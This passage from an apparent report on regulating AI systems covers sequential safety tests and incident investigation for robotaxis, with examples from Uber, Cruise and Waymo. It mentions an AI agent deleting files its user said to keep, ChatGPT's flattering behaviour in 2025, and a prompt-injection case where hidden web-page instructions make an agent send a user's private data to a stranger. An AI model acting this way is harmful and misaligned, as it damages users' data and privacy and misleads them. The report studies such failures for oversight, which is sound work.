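The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 1,000 tests, each must reach 0.005%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But the correction also demands much stronger evidence of danger. At the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, two deaths trigger an alarm in a single 5% test if they happen within about 33 million miles. After the correction, they would have to happen within the first 920,000 miles.

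The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the share of signals that are false. The regulator ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.005% for the smallest, 0.05% for the tenth smallest, and so on in proportion. The regulator then finds the largest p-value within its limit and treats it and all smaller ones as signals.

In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) compared these methods by simulating studies with 20 outcomes, three of which were real effects. Uncorrected tests found 2.4 of the three on average, but 22% of their findings were false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure found 1.5, with 4% false, and Bonferroni found 1.3, with 2% false. A regulator choosing which systems to ask about can probably tolerate a few false alarms, so Benjamini–Hochberg suits that decision. Bonferroni makes more sense if each signal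 would lead to something as disruptive as a suspension.

Neither correction helps much with a cluster that nobody thought of beforehand, because nobody can count all the patterns that someone might have noticed. The regulator can instead treat the cluster as a hypothesis and test it only on later incidents. If four crashes at dusk prompted the hypothesis, the regulator leaves those four out and starts counting from the next one. Meanwhile, engineers can check the logs of the original four for a shared fault.

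### From Wald's test to the maximized version

In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a test that allows for repeated looks. His sequential probability ratio test compares two hypotheses after every incident. Under one, the system is no worse than the baseline. Under the other, its relative risk is some chosen value r. If c is the number of incidents so far and μ is the number expected at the baseline rate, the Poisson model gives the likelihood ratio

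r^c × e^((1 − r)μ)

which is how many times more probable the record is under the second hypothesis than under the first. Each incident multiplies the ratio by r, and it shrinks steadily as the system accumulates use without incidents. The test signals danger when the ratio rises to an upper limit and clears the system when it falls to a lower one. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power, the limits are approximately 0.80/0.05 = 16 and 0.20/0.95 = 0.21. On average, Wald's test reaches a decision with fewer observations than a test whose length is fixed in advance.

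The test's result depends on r, which the regulator has to choose. If r is 2, three incidents can never raise an alarm, however soon they happen, because the ratio can't exceed 2³, or 8, which is below the alarm threshold. If r is 5, three incidents raise an alarm as long as μ is still below about 0.51. But a test with r = 5 will usually clear a fleet that is only twice as dangerous as the baseline. Such a fleet has, on average, two incidents for every one expected at the baseline rate. Those two incidents multiply the ratio by 25, but the other part of the formula divides it by e⁴, or about 55, so the ratio tends to fall.

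The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this difficulty when it began checking vaccine records every week, and it adopted a version that doesn't need a chosen r. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, describe this maximized test, MaxSPRT, which the agency's Vaccine Safety Datalink has used to monitor all new childhood vaccines. After each incident, it uses the value of r that makes the ratio as large as possible. The logarithm of the ratio is (1 − r)μ + c ln(r), and its slope, −μ + c/r, is zero when r = c/μ. That is simply the observed relative risk. Substituting it gives the test statistic

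(μ − c) + c ln(c/μ)

with a value of zero whenever c is no larger than μ. For three incidents where 0.4 were expected, it is 0.4 − 3 + 3 × ln(7.5), or 3.44.

Choosing r after the fact makes the evidence against the system look as strong as possible, so the statistic needs a stricter limit, called the critical value, than Wald's ratio does. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* (Schuemie, Bu and colleagues, 2023) describes one way to find it. The regulator simulates a million histories of a system that is no worse than the baseline, notes the highest value the statistic reaches in each, and picks the level that only 5% of those highest values exceed. Kulldorff and Silva calculated the critical values exactly.

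The regulator must also set a limit on surveillance, T, measured in expected incidents rather than months. With T = 20, surveillance would last 1.8 billion miles for deaths at the US death rate, but only 5.3 million miles for injury crashes at the rate of 3.77 per million miles that Waymo uses for human drivers. Longer surveillance creates more chances for a false alarm, so the critical value rises with T, but slowly, from 2.85 at T = 1 to 3.63 at T = 20 and 4.32 at T = 1,000.

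### Requiring a minimum number of incidents

With T = 20, this test can signal after a single death if it happens in roughly the first 900,000 miles. Kulldorff and Silva studied the effect of requiring at least M incidents before the test can signal. Their results for T = 20 are below. Time to signal is the expected count, μ, when the test signals, averaged over the systems that trigger a signal.

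| Minimum incidents, M | Power at relative risk 2 | Time to signal at relative risk 2 | At relative risk 4 | At relative risk 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.921 | 6.96 | 1.41 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.936 | 6.62 | 1.37 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.948 | 6.57 | 1.65 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.957 | 6.96 | 2.51 | 1.00 |

If the system is twice as dangerous as the baseline, moving from M = 1 to M = 3 raises the power from 0.921 to 0.936 and shortens the average time to signal from 6.96 to 6.62. The average falls even though M = 3 rules out signals from one or two incidents, because those signals no longer use up part of the 5% allowance for false alarms. The critical value can therefore fall from 3.63 to 3.29, so moderately high counts are enough to trigger a signal.

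This delays the signal for extremely dangerous systems. At a relative risk of 10, the average time to signal is slightly longer with M = 3 and more than three times as long with M = 10. Kulldorff and Silva conclude that any M from 3 to 6 is reasonable, and they suggest 4 for anyone who wants a single number.

The regulator still has to count from the first day. If it waited until μ reached 3 to run its first analysis, a system ten times as dangerous as the baseline would have had about 30 incidents by then. The minimum applies only to this test of the rate and is no reason to ignore a single incident that reveals a serious fault. The next section discusses such incidents.

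### Applying the rule

For T = 20 and M = 3, the critical value is 3.288. From this, the regulator can work out in advance how low μ must be for each incident to trigger a signal. The third incident triggers one if μ is still below about 0.425, the fourth if it is below 0.79 and the fifth if it is below 1.2. The regulator then only needs to keep running totals of incidents and expected incidents.

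For deaths, the rule raises an alarm if the third occurs within the first 39 million miles, the fourth within 72 million or the fifth within about 110 million. A third death at 50 million miles would not raise an alarm, although a fleet at the baseline rate has only a 2% chance of that many deaths by then. That figure applies to a single check planned at 50 million miles. The rule is stricter because it also accounts for every other point in 1.8 billion miles at which it could have raised an alarm.

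The hypothetical fleet with two deaths in 20 million miles has a statistic of 2.65, and the rule doesn't permit a signal from two deaths anyway. If the regulator had chosen T = 1 and M = 2, the critical value would have been 2.37, and the second death would have signalled. A regulator that chose T and M after the deaths could therefore get whichever answer it wanted, so it needs to publish both values beforehand.

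The observed relative risk at the moment of a signal is usually higher than the true relative risk. A third incident can't trigger a signal unless the observed relative risk is at least 7, so a fleet whose true relative risk is 3 will look far more dangerous than it is if the signal comes that early. A regulator that wants to know how dangerous the fleet is should rely more on the incidents after the signal.

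The rule also corrects only for repeated tests of one system for one hazard. If an agency applies it to 1,000 such pairs, it should still expect up to 50 false alarms by the time every pair reaches T.

### Tests with no end date

When μ reaches T, the test has used up its 5% allowance, so the regulator must stop watching or start again with a new one. An AI system may stay in service for many years after that. Newer methods, called anytime-valid tests, need no end date.

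They work like a series of bets. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, incident by incident, that the system is worse than the baseline, at odds that are fair if the system exactly matches the baseline. If it does match, Ville's inequality (1939) implies that the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, no matter how long the betting continues. So a regulator that signals when the gambler's total reaches $20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm. ter Schure, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2020), in *The Safe Logrank Test*, note that the guarantee holds for any stopping rule that doesn't use future data, including "stop when your boss tells you to". Statisticians call the gambler's total an e-value, which is unrelated to the E-value for confounding described earlier.

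Wald's likelihood ratio is a bet of this kind, so the regulator can make his test anytime-valid by removing the lower limit and setting the upper limit at 20. The regulator still has to choose r, and a test designed to detect a fivefold risk may never flag a fleet that is only moderately dangerous.

Lindon and Kallus (2024), in *Anytime-Valid Continuous-Time Confidence Processes for Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes*, avoid that choice by spreading the bet over all values of r. They developed their method at Netflix to monitor events such as crash reports after a software change. If the weights come from the open-minded Gamma(1, 1) prior used earlier, the winnings are

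c! × e^μ / (1 + μ)^(c + 1)

This test will eventually detect any lasting difference from the baseline rate. The next table compares the four tests. An incident triggers a signal only if μ is still below the value in the table, so a lower value means a stricter test.

| Incident | Ordinary 5% test, repeated | MaxSPRT (T = 20, M = 3) | No end date, aimed at r = 5 | No end date, spread over all r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
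| 3rd | 0.82 | 0.425 | 0.46 | never signals |
| 4th | 1.37 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 5th | 1.97 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.45 |
| 10th | 5.4 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 20th | 13.3 | 10.6 | 7.3 | 9.0 |

The spread-out bet is much slower than MaxSPRT over the first few incidents, partly because it also tests for unusually low rates. The bet on a fivefold risk is no slower than MaxSPRT at the start but is slower later, when smaller excesses could be detected. A regulator that mainly fears a very dangerous system might reasonably use the fivefold bet for early warnings and keep a separate test, with its own share of the 5%, for smaller excesses.

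Simulated trials also show that anytime-valid tests can take longer to detect a real effect. Patra and Jha simulated a study in which the data were checked 100 times. With no real effect, repeated tests at the 5% level gave a false alarm in 37.6% of studies, compared with 2.2% for an anytime-valid test. With a small real effect, the anytime-valid test had detected it in 21% of studies by the time each group had 200 people, while a single test planned for that size would have detected it in 52%. By 1,000 people per group, the anytime-valid test had detected it in 92%.

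Group sequential tests are an older alternative for regulators that review the evidence on fixed dates. They set a separate, stricter threshold for each planned look. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulated a trial with 20 planned looks, in which a group sequential test had 86.1% power and an anytime-valid test had 72.3%. Under continuous monitoring, the anytime-valid test had more power. An agency that meets every quarter could therefore use the group sequential test, provided that it keeps to the schedule. But serious incidents tend to bring unscheduled meetings, and then the test's guarantee no longer holds.

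### What can make a signal wrong

All of these calculations treat μ as known. If the regulator's baseline is half what it should be, an ordinary fleet will appear to have a relative risk of 2. With T = 20 and M = 3, that fleet has a 94% chance of triggering a false alarm, and correcting for repeated looks will not prevent it. Even if the baseline is only a third too low, the chance is 49%.

Such errors are common in vaccine monitoring. Schuemie and colleagues tested whether the 2009 swine flu vaccine was linked to 93 conditions that nobody thinks it causes, such as a bruised toe, so every signal was a false alarm. They ran the tests every month for nine months, using expected counts from the previous year's health records.

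| Correction | Share of conditions with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 28.0% |
| Repeated looks only (MaxSPRT) | 18.3% |
| Baseline errors only | 10.8% |
| Both | 5.4% |

Schuemie and colleagues corrected the baseline for each condition by using the errors for other conditions that vaccination doesn't cause to estimate how wrong the expected count was likely to be. A vehicle regulator would struggle to make the same correction, because it would need dozens of crash types that driving software can't influence. It may do better with their other design, which compared each person's weeks after vaccination with the same person's other weeks. Without any correction, that design produced false alarms for only 4.3% of conditions. For AI systems, the nearest equivalent is probably to compare two software versions running at the same time. Lindon and Kallus provide an anytime-valid test for this,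 which needs no outside baseline if the versions get equal use. The test can show that an update made things worse, but not whether either version is acceptably safe.

The baseline can also change. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recalls that an early trial of the CDC's system made an older whooping cough vaccine look less likely to cause seizures than its replacement, although earlier studies had led the team to expect the opposite. Recorded seizure rates had been changing, most likely because the clinics had become better at collecting data. A regulator's baseline would shift in the same way if the fraction of incidents reported rose after a burst of publicity.

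Even a few reports that later prove mistaken can make false alarms much more common. In *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, Silva and Maro (2026) simulated a test designed for a 5% false alarm rate. The rate rose to 8.5% if one counted event turned out not to be real, and to 17% if three did. They suggest deciding in advance how many such errors to allow for and raising the thresholds to match. Allowing for one error brought the rate back to about 5% when there was one, but delayed the average signal by around 15%. A regulator of automated vehicles would need to allow for some errors, because it often takes months to establish whether a car contributed to a crash.

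The tests also assume that incidents are independent. If they always came in pairs, as in the earlier example, a fleet at the baseline rate would have a 6% chance of reaching four incidents before μ reached 0.79, compared with less than 1% if they were independent. That one line of the rule would then exceed the entire 5% allowance. The regulator can count incidents that happen at the same moment and from the same cause as one event, as long as it calculates the baseline in the same way.

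When the expected counts are good, the method finds real dangers. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (Suling and Pigeot, 2012) describes a test of MaxSPRT on the past records of about eight million insured Americans. The method detected the known harms of four out of five drugs and raised no alarm for two drugs included as harmless controls.

Even a correct signal shows only that there have been more incidents than the baseline predicts, not that the system caused them. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 vaccine monitoring studies and found that two-thirds only looked for signals and reported no rigorous follow-up of those they found. If a robotaxi fleet sets off an alarm for injury crashes, the software may have become worse, or the company may have moved its cars to busier streets. To find out which, the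 regulator needs the crash logs and the mileage by road type.

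## When one investigated incident is enough

A sequential test treats every incident as one more unit in a count, whatever caused it. But an investigator who works out why a single crash happened can sometimes predict others without any count. The reasoning has four premises:

1. Investigators know what caused the incident.
2. The cause lies in the system's design.
3. Every copy of the system has that design.
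4. The conditions that set off the fault will occur again.

If all four are true, a regulator should expect more incidents of the same kind until somebody changes the design or keeps the system away from those conditions. The argument uses no baseline, so it applies even to a fleet that is much safer than human drivers. (Whether to suspend such a fleet is a separate question, which depends on the costs.)

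The number of further incidents to expect is

uses × share of uses with the triggering conditions × chance of failure under those conditions

Suppose a stone cracks a brake pipe in one car, and ten times a day that car is in a situation where its weakened brakes could cause a crash. A mechanic can end the danger by repairing that car. If a car instead crashes because of a weakness in braking software that 3,000 cars share, the fleet faces 30,000 such situations a day, and repairing that car still leaves 29,990. A cracked pipe can also come from a bad batch, in which case it is evidence about every car with a pipe from that batch.

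### Where the reasoning can fail

If investigators misread the cause, the company may fix something harmless and leave the real fault in place. Misreading is a particular risk with trained models. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that the cause of ChatGPT's flattering behaviour in April 2025 was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial individually. Engineers can be more confident about the cause if they can reproduce a failure and then stop it by changing only the part they suspect.

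The cause may also lie partly outside the design. If a web page contains hidden instructions that make an AI agent send its user's private data to a stranger, both the page and the agent's failure to filter what it reads are part of the cause. Blocking that page prevents one attack, but other agents with the same weak filter will still follow hidden instructions on other pages.

Copies of an AI system that look identical may differ. Waymo installed its school bus fix gradually, between November 5 and 17, 2025, so two of its cars on the same street could have been running different software. Maps, sensors and local settings can also differ, and a fault in one city's map is not evidence about cars in other cities.

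Whether the conditions will recur depends on how broadly we describe them. The exact circumstances in which a pedestrian crossed in front of a car will never recur, but pedestrians cross in front of cars all the time. The description should include only the conditions that were necessary for the failure, which the investigation has to identify. Even then, one occurrence is weak evidence of how often those conditions arise. If they arose once in 20 million miles, the exact 95% confidence interval for the expected number of occurrences in the next 20 million miles is 0.03 to 5.57. Ordinary driving logs can narrow this range because they also record the times when the conditions arose and nothing went wrong.

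When the conditions that cause a fault are known, a company can reduce the risk before it has a repair. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could drive cars into standing water on faster roads. Waymo had no permanent fix, so it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. It later restricted freeway driving because of another fault, which could take cars into closed construction zones on freeways.

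The behaviour may also vary at random between runs. Suppose an AI agent deletes files that its user told it to keep, and investigators repeat the task 300 times without another deletion. By the rule of three, the chance of a deletion could still be as high as 1% per run, or up to 1,000 deletions a day if people give agents similar tasks 100,000 times a day. The rate could also be close to zero, since a system with millions of users will eventually produce even a one-in-a-million failure. In such cases the regulator needs many more replays, or a count of deletions in real use, to find out whether the failure is common.

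### The Uber death in Arizona

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with one operator in the driver's seat, and the road was dry and lit by street lights, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

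According to Smart Cities Dive's account of the NTSB's findings, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before. A car travelling at the road's 45 mph limit would cover about 290 feet in the intervening 4.4 seconds. The system kept changing its classification of her, and the NTSB found that it "was unable to correctly predict the path of the detected object" (quoted in Streetsblog SF, 2019). KPBS (2019) reported that the system did not recognise her as a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk and that its braking was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

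The four premises hold up well here. The failure was in how the software classified people, predicted their movements and braked, and nothing suggests it was peculiar to one vehicle. The triggering conditions were ordinary too. Herzberg was 360 feet from the nearest crosswalk, but pedestrians had used that stretch before. According to Fortune (2019), Uber later told the NTSB that its new software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This supports the view that the design was at fault, although it is Uber's own claim. Because the company had made extensive changes, it also doesn't show which part mattered most.

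According to Streetsblog California (2019), the investigation also found that the team running Uber's Arizona tests had no formal safety plan, no dedicated safety staff and no proper operating procedures. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut test drivers from two per car to one. The remaining driver was watching a video on a phone and did not see Herzberg in time.

The driver was there to catch the software's mistakes, so poor supervision made every fault in the software more dangerous, including those nobody had discovered. Better path prediction and a second driver could each have addressed only one of the two problems. A regulator that let the tests resume after checking only one would have left much of the danger in place.

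### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph. It then tried to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph and dragging her about 20 feet, according to Smart Cities Dive. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, traced the dragging to three errors. The system did not detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. As a result, it drove on when it should have made an emergency stop. Exponent also concluded that a human driver would have done better, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

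The dragging did not depend on how the woman came to be in front of the robotaxi. A car will rarely throw somebody into a robotaxi's path, but that is not a reason for a regulator to dismiss the crash as a freak event. The same dragging could happen after any collision that left a person under the car or against it, if the system made the same errors. Those conditions are uncommon, so a small fleet might go a long time without a second case, but the injuries could be severe when it came.

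Teoh and colleagues write that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to shut down automated driving programmes, though they may not represent automated vehicle crashes in general. That would be a serious objection to estimating a crash rate from either one, but it is a weaker objection to acting on the faults involved, because an unusual crash can expose a fault that will cause more crashes.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 22 days after the crash. According to Cruise's announcement, the DMV stated, in part, that Cruise had failed to disclose at a meeting the morning after the crash that the car had moved forward and dragged the woman. A 45-second video showed the dragging, but regulators received only part of it. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its conduct, blamed "internet connectivity issues," Electrek (2024) reported. The firm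 found poor leadership but no intentional deception, according to SiliconANGLE's *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident* (2024).

The finding of no deception deserves some caution. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. Smith also notes that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, so it did not keep the fact from every regulator.

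The missing information is evidence about how far a regulator can rely on Cruise's reports, not evidence that its cars crashed more often or handled collisions worse. Suppose the DMV believed it was hearing about 90% of serious incidents in full, and now thinks the share could be as low as 30%. The same number of reports could then represent up to three times as many incidents. A regulator that depends on the company for its facts could reasonably suspend a permit for this reason alone, whether the cause was concealment or a bad connection that nobody followed up.

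The two problems also need different remedies. After the crash, Cruise's chief executive resigned and the company dismissed nine executives, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). New managers might report more candidly, but replacing managers doesn't help a car detect a person underneath it.

### When an update follows the incident

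A company can change the software within weeks of an incident and argue that the old evidence no longer counts. Waymo's school bus recall is a good test of this argument because a software update caused the fault.

Waymo's cars have features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on August 20, 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that release, the system could classify a car that was yielding to a school bus as blocking it, and drive the car on to get out of the way. The features had not caused this problem before. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing stopped buses. In the recall report it filed with NHTSA in December, Waymo reported that all 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect, and listed 12 citations and no collisions.

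Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter dated November 20, reports five violations since Waymo's assurance on November 5 that software updates were in place. The school district thought the fix had failed, but the violations were weak evidence of that because some of the cars may not have received the new software until November 17. The district's demand that Waymo stop driving during set hours each morning and afternoon may still have been reasonable.

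Incidents that occur after a fix are harder to dismiss. In the recall query it opened on November 6, 2026, NHTSA said that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified occurred after the fix was completed. It did not publish the total, which is confidential according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), and "a majority" could mean anything from 51% to 99%.

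Whether the rate fell depends on that share and on how much more exposure there was after the fix. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November. The query came 51 weeks after the fix. If schools were closed for 15 of those weeks, 36 remain, or four times as many as before.

The mileage suggests a larger ratio. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that Waymo had driven 127 million miles by the end of September 2025. By the end of December the total was 170.7 million, which implies about 30 million miles in the nine weeks. FutureSearch reports that Waymo's weekly mileage then rose from about 3.9 million in the second quarter of 2026 to 6 million by late November. The total since the fix is therefore probably around 200 million miles, or seven times as many. That ratio may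 be too high for the 2,895 vehicles in the query, because other vehicles may have driven some of the extra miles.

The next table shows how the incident rate would have changed for several possible shares.

| Share of incidents after the fix | Change in rate if exposure was 4 times as large | Change in rate if exposure was 7 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 69% lower | 83% lower |
| 70% | 42% lower | 67% lower |
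| 85% | 42% higher | 19% lower |
| 95% | Nearly 5 times as high | Nearly 3 times as high |

Two other features of the data could distort the comparison. People probably reported a larger share of the later incidents, because by then Waymo's trouble with school buses was well known. NHTSA also asked for incidents from the previous three years in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), so some of the incidents counted as before the fix may also predate the faulty release.

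Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. If so, the recent rate must be much lower than in autumn 2025, when the 12 citations came within about seven weeks. At that pace, there would have been more than 30 in the roughly 20 weeks of school between the end of March and early November. This comparison assumes that police and school districts were still issuing citations as readily as before, and it doesn't show whether the November fix or some later change caused the drop.

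### Whether the fault itself is gone

A claim that a fix completely removed a fault is much easier to refute than a claim that it lowered the rate of incidents. One later incident with the same cause refutes the first claim, however many miles the fleet has driven since the fix. Similar behavior alone isn't enough, because two cars can pass a stopped school bus for different reasons.

School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin's total reached 24 violations by mid-January 2026, five more than in the November letter. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, so it is likely to notice violations that another city would miss. The NTSB describes one of the January incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, an empty Waymo car stopped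 for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

This incident appears to differ from the recalled fault, in which the software itself determined that the car was blocking the bus, so the November fix might not have prevented it even if it worked perfectly. The same reasoning from a known cause can still be applied to the new one. If the assistant made an isolated mistake, the incident resembles the cracked brake pipe. If the system lets any assistant's wrong answer override a correct decision to stop, the design is flawed, and every car that relies on remote assistance may share the flaw. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

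Only one of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning was Waymo's, and Austin records more than 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers. These numbers matter for comparing Waymo with human drivers, but they don't help a regulator decide whether Waymo's repair worked.

### Discounting evidence from earlier versions

A regulator can treat the success of a fix as a probability and update it as the new software accumulates use. Let f be the probability that the fix failed, and m the number of repeats that would be expected by now if it had. After a period with no repeats, Bayes' rule gives

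new f = f × e^(−m) / (f × e^(−m) + 1 − f)

Suppose the old fault caused 1.5 incidents a week and the regulator initially puts f, the probability that the fix failed, at 30%. If a failed fix would leave the rate unchanged, then m, the number of repeats expected in two weeks under a failed fix, is 3, and two weeks without a repeat lower f to 2%. If a failed fix would still prevent nine out of ten incidents, m is only 0.3, and f is still 24% after the same two weeks. One confirmed repeat of the same fault raises f to 100% in either case.

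The same probability, f, can also weight old incidents. An old incident counts as f of an incident if the update was meant to remove its cause, and as a full incident if the update left its cause alone.

Suppose the hypothetical fleet's two deaths in 20 million miles both happened in the first 15 million, after which the company updated the software. The update was meant to remove the cause of one crash, with a 10% chance that it failed, and didn't address the cause of the other. With the open-minded Gamma(1, 1) prior, the average relative risk is (1 + weighted deaths) / (1 + expected deaths).

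| Treatment of the old evidence | Weighted deaths | Expected deaths at the baseline rate | Average relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything in full | 2 | 0.218 | 2.5 |
| Weight each death by its cause | 1.1 | 0.218 | 1.7 |
| Start again after the update | 0 | 0.055 | 0.9 |

Restarting the record after an update makes the fleet look slightly safer than human drivers, mainly because so little evidence remains that the estimate depends mostly on the prior. It would also let a company erase its record by releasing an update every month. However, counting all the earlier evidence in full gives a company no credit for a repair that works.

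To choose the weights, a regulator has to know which version each car was running and what caused each incident. In its information request to Waymo, NHTSA asked for both, and for the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. If the agency also had this data for the period since the fix, it could calculate failures per encounter for each version and cause. Those rates would be far more informative than the share of incidents that came after November 17.

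An update can introduce a new fault, so if a release changes the system broadly, the regulator should give less weight to earlier miles without incidents as well as to earlier incidents. For example, Waymo's vehicles drove their first 100 million miles before the release that introduced the school bus fault.

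## How vehicle regulators decide to investigate and recall

In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints from the public, opened 37 investigations and oversaw 966 recalls. Most recalls therefore happened without a formal investigation. US law gives a manufacturer five working days to file a recall report once it knows, or should know, that its product has a safety defect. Many companies file after informal talks with the agency.

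NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020) describes the steps a case can go through:

1. Staff read the complaints daily, along with companies' reports of deaths, injuries, warranty claims and equipment failures, and discard those that don't concern safety.
2. An investigator looks for similar incidents and scores the risk.
3. If the risk seems high enough, NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation and asks the company for technical data and records of related incidents.
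4. If it needs tests or more data, it moves on to an engineering analysis.
5. If the evidence points to a defect and the company still hasn't acted, NHTSA sends a letter requesting a recall.
6. If the company refuses, NHTSA can publish an initial decision, hear objections and then order a recall. A company that defies the order has to defend itself in court.

The scoring in the second step helps to explain why NHTSA sets no number of reports that must come in before it investigates.

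### How severity and frequency combine

The investigator places the suspected fault in a table called a risk matrix. The rows depend on how badly the fault could hurt someone and whether a typical driver would notice it in time, for instance from a warning light or a strange noise. The columns are five levels of frequency, based on the number of incidents over a set period and adjusted so that products can be compared. NHTSA's general example looks like this:

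| Likely injury | Warning to the driver | Level 1 (rarest) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or fatal | Little or none | Yellow | Red | Red | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Little or none | Green | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |
| Severe or fatal | Good | Green | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| Moderate | Good | Green | Green | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Minor | Not considered | Green | Green | Green | Green | Yellow |

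A fault can't be rated green if it can kill without warning, or red if it causes only minor injuries, regardless of how often it occurs. NHTSA has separate matrices for particular hazards, such as loss of steering, each with its own frequency levels. The general example doesn't give the rates that separate its frequency levels, so a company can't use it to work out how many incidents would give its product a red rating.

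Incidents count toward the same frequency only if they seem to share a fault, meaning a similar part that fails in a similar way under similar conditions. The matrix also relies on a driver being able to respond to a warning. An empty robotaxi has no driver, so most of its dangerous faults would presumably fall in the rows for little or no warning.

### How closely NHTSA follows its process

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general audited this process in *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety* (2023). NHTSA aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in 120 days and an engineering analysis in 365. In a sample of 27 investigations from 2018 and 2019, 26 missed their targets. The preliminary evaluations had been open for 617 days on average, and the engineering analyses for 1,001. Seven of eight investigations from 2021 also missed their targets,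 but their preliminary evaluations averaged 296 days. Half of the 2021 investigations were still open when the auditors counted, so the final average will have been higher and the improvement smaller than it appears.

NHTSA had also given no priority score to 74 of the 182 issues under review in September 2021, including some that involved fires and fuel leaks. The auditors picked the two highest-priority issues in each of NHTSA's five investigative divisions and checked on them again more than eight months later. NHTSA was still reviewing five of the ten and had not opened an investigation into any of those five, although three of them were red.

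An issue with a red score goes to a weekly meeting of managers, but they don't have to open an investigation. The matrix therefore guides their judgment and is not a trigger, meaning a rule set in advance for what evidence starts an investigation. An issue can also reach the meeting if it is of "high interest", a term that NHTSA has not defined. Staff told the auditors that it could mean media attention or a link to driver-assistance systems. In one division, over half of the issues opened between October 2021 and April 2022 concerned a single manufacturer whose cars have such systems. That company may have deserved the attention, but the auditors' findings suggest that two faults with the same score can have quite different chances of being investigated.

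Understaffing, which Damavandi and Astvansh emphasised, is probably only part of the explanation. The defects office grew from 54 people in 2016 to 88 in 2021, yet it opened about as many investigations a year as before. NHTSA would reply that recalls are the better measure, because frequent talks with manufacturers lead to earlier recalls without an investigation. That is plausible, but informal talks can fail. In one case the inspector general describes, NHTSA declined to investigate because it expected a manufacturer to act. Four months later the manufacturer had done nothing and couldn't remember discussing the problem.

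### What the government has to prove

If a dispute over a recall reaches court, the government has to prove that the product has a defect and that the defect creates an unreasonable risk. American courts worked out what this means largely in cases against General Motors (GM).

The first of these cases started with a single crash. In 1968 the consumer advocate Ralph Nader reported an injury after a wheel failed on a GM pickup truck, and NHTSA's predecessor opened an investigation. GM had fitted 810,000 wheels of that type to about 200,000 trucks. The government eventually collected sworn statements from 160 owners about 436 failures. A statistician estimated that the government could have documented 1,503 failures if it had contacted every owner known to have reported a failure.

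*United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), a D.C. Circuit appeals decision known as the Wheels case, defines a defect as "a significant number of failures in normal operation", where "significant" only means more than trivial. The court said the number "normally will not be a substantial percentage" of the parts made and depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. It had no doubt that the government had shown a significant number, though even the estimate of 1,503 failures was only 0.19% of the wheels.

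The government didn't have to explain why the wheels broke. If a part should last as long as the vehicle, a significant number of failures is enough to create a presumption of a defect. The manufacturer can then rebut it by proving that owners misused the product in ways it couldn't have foreseen. GM blamed overloading, and the court sent the case back for trial on that point. The court also noted that a plate on each truck gave a maximum weight of 7,500 pounds, although the real limit with these wheels was between 5,500 and 6,700. Printing the wrong limit on a truck makes it hard for a manufacturer to argue that it couldn't have foreseen overloading.

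Investigators have less to prove under this test than when they argue from one crash, because with enough failures the government can win its case without knowing the cause.

### When a defect is an unreasonable risk

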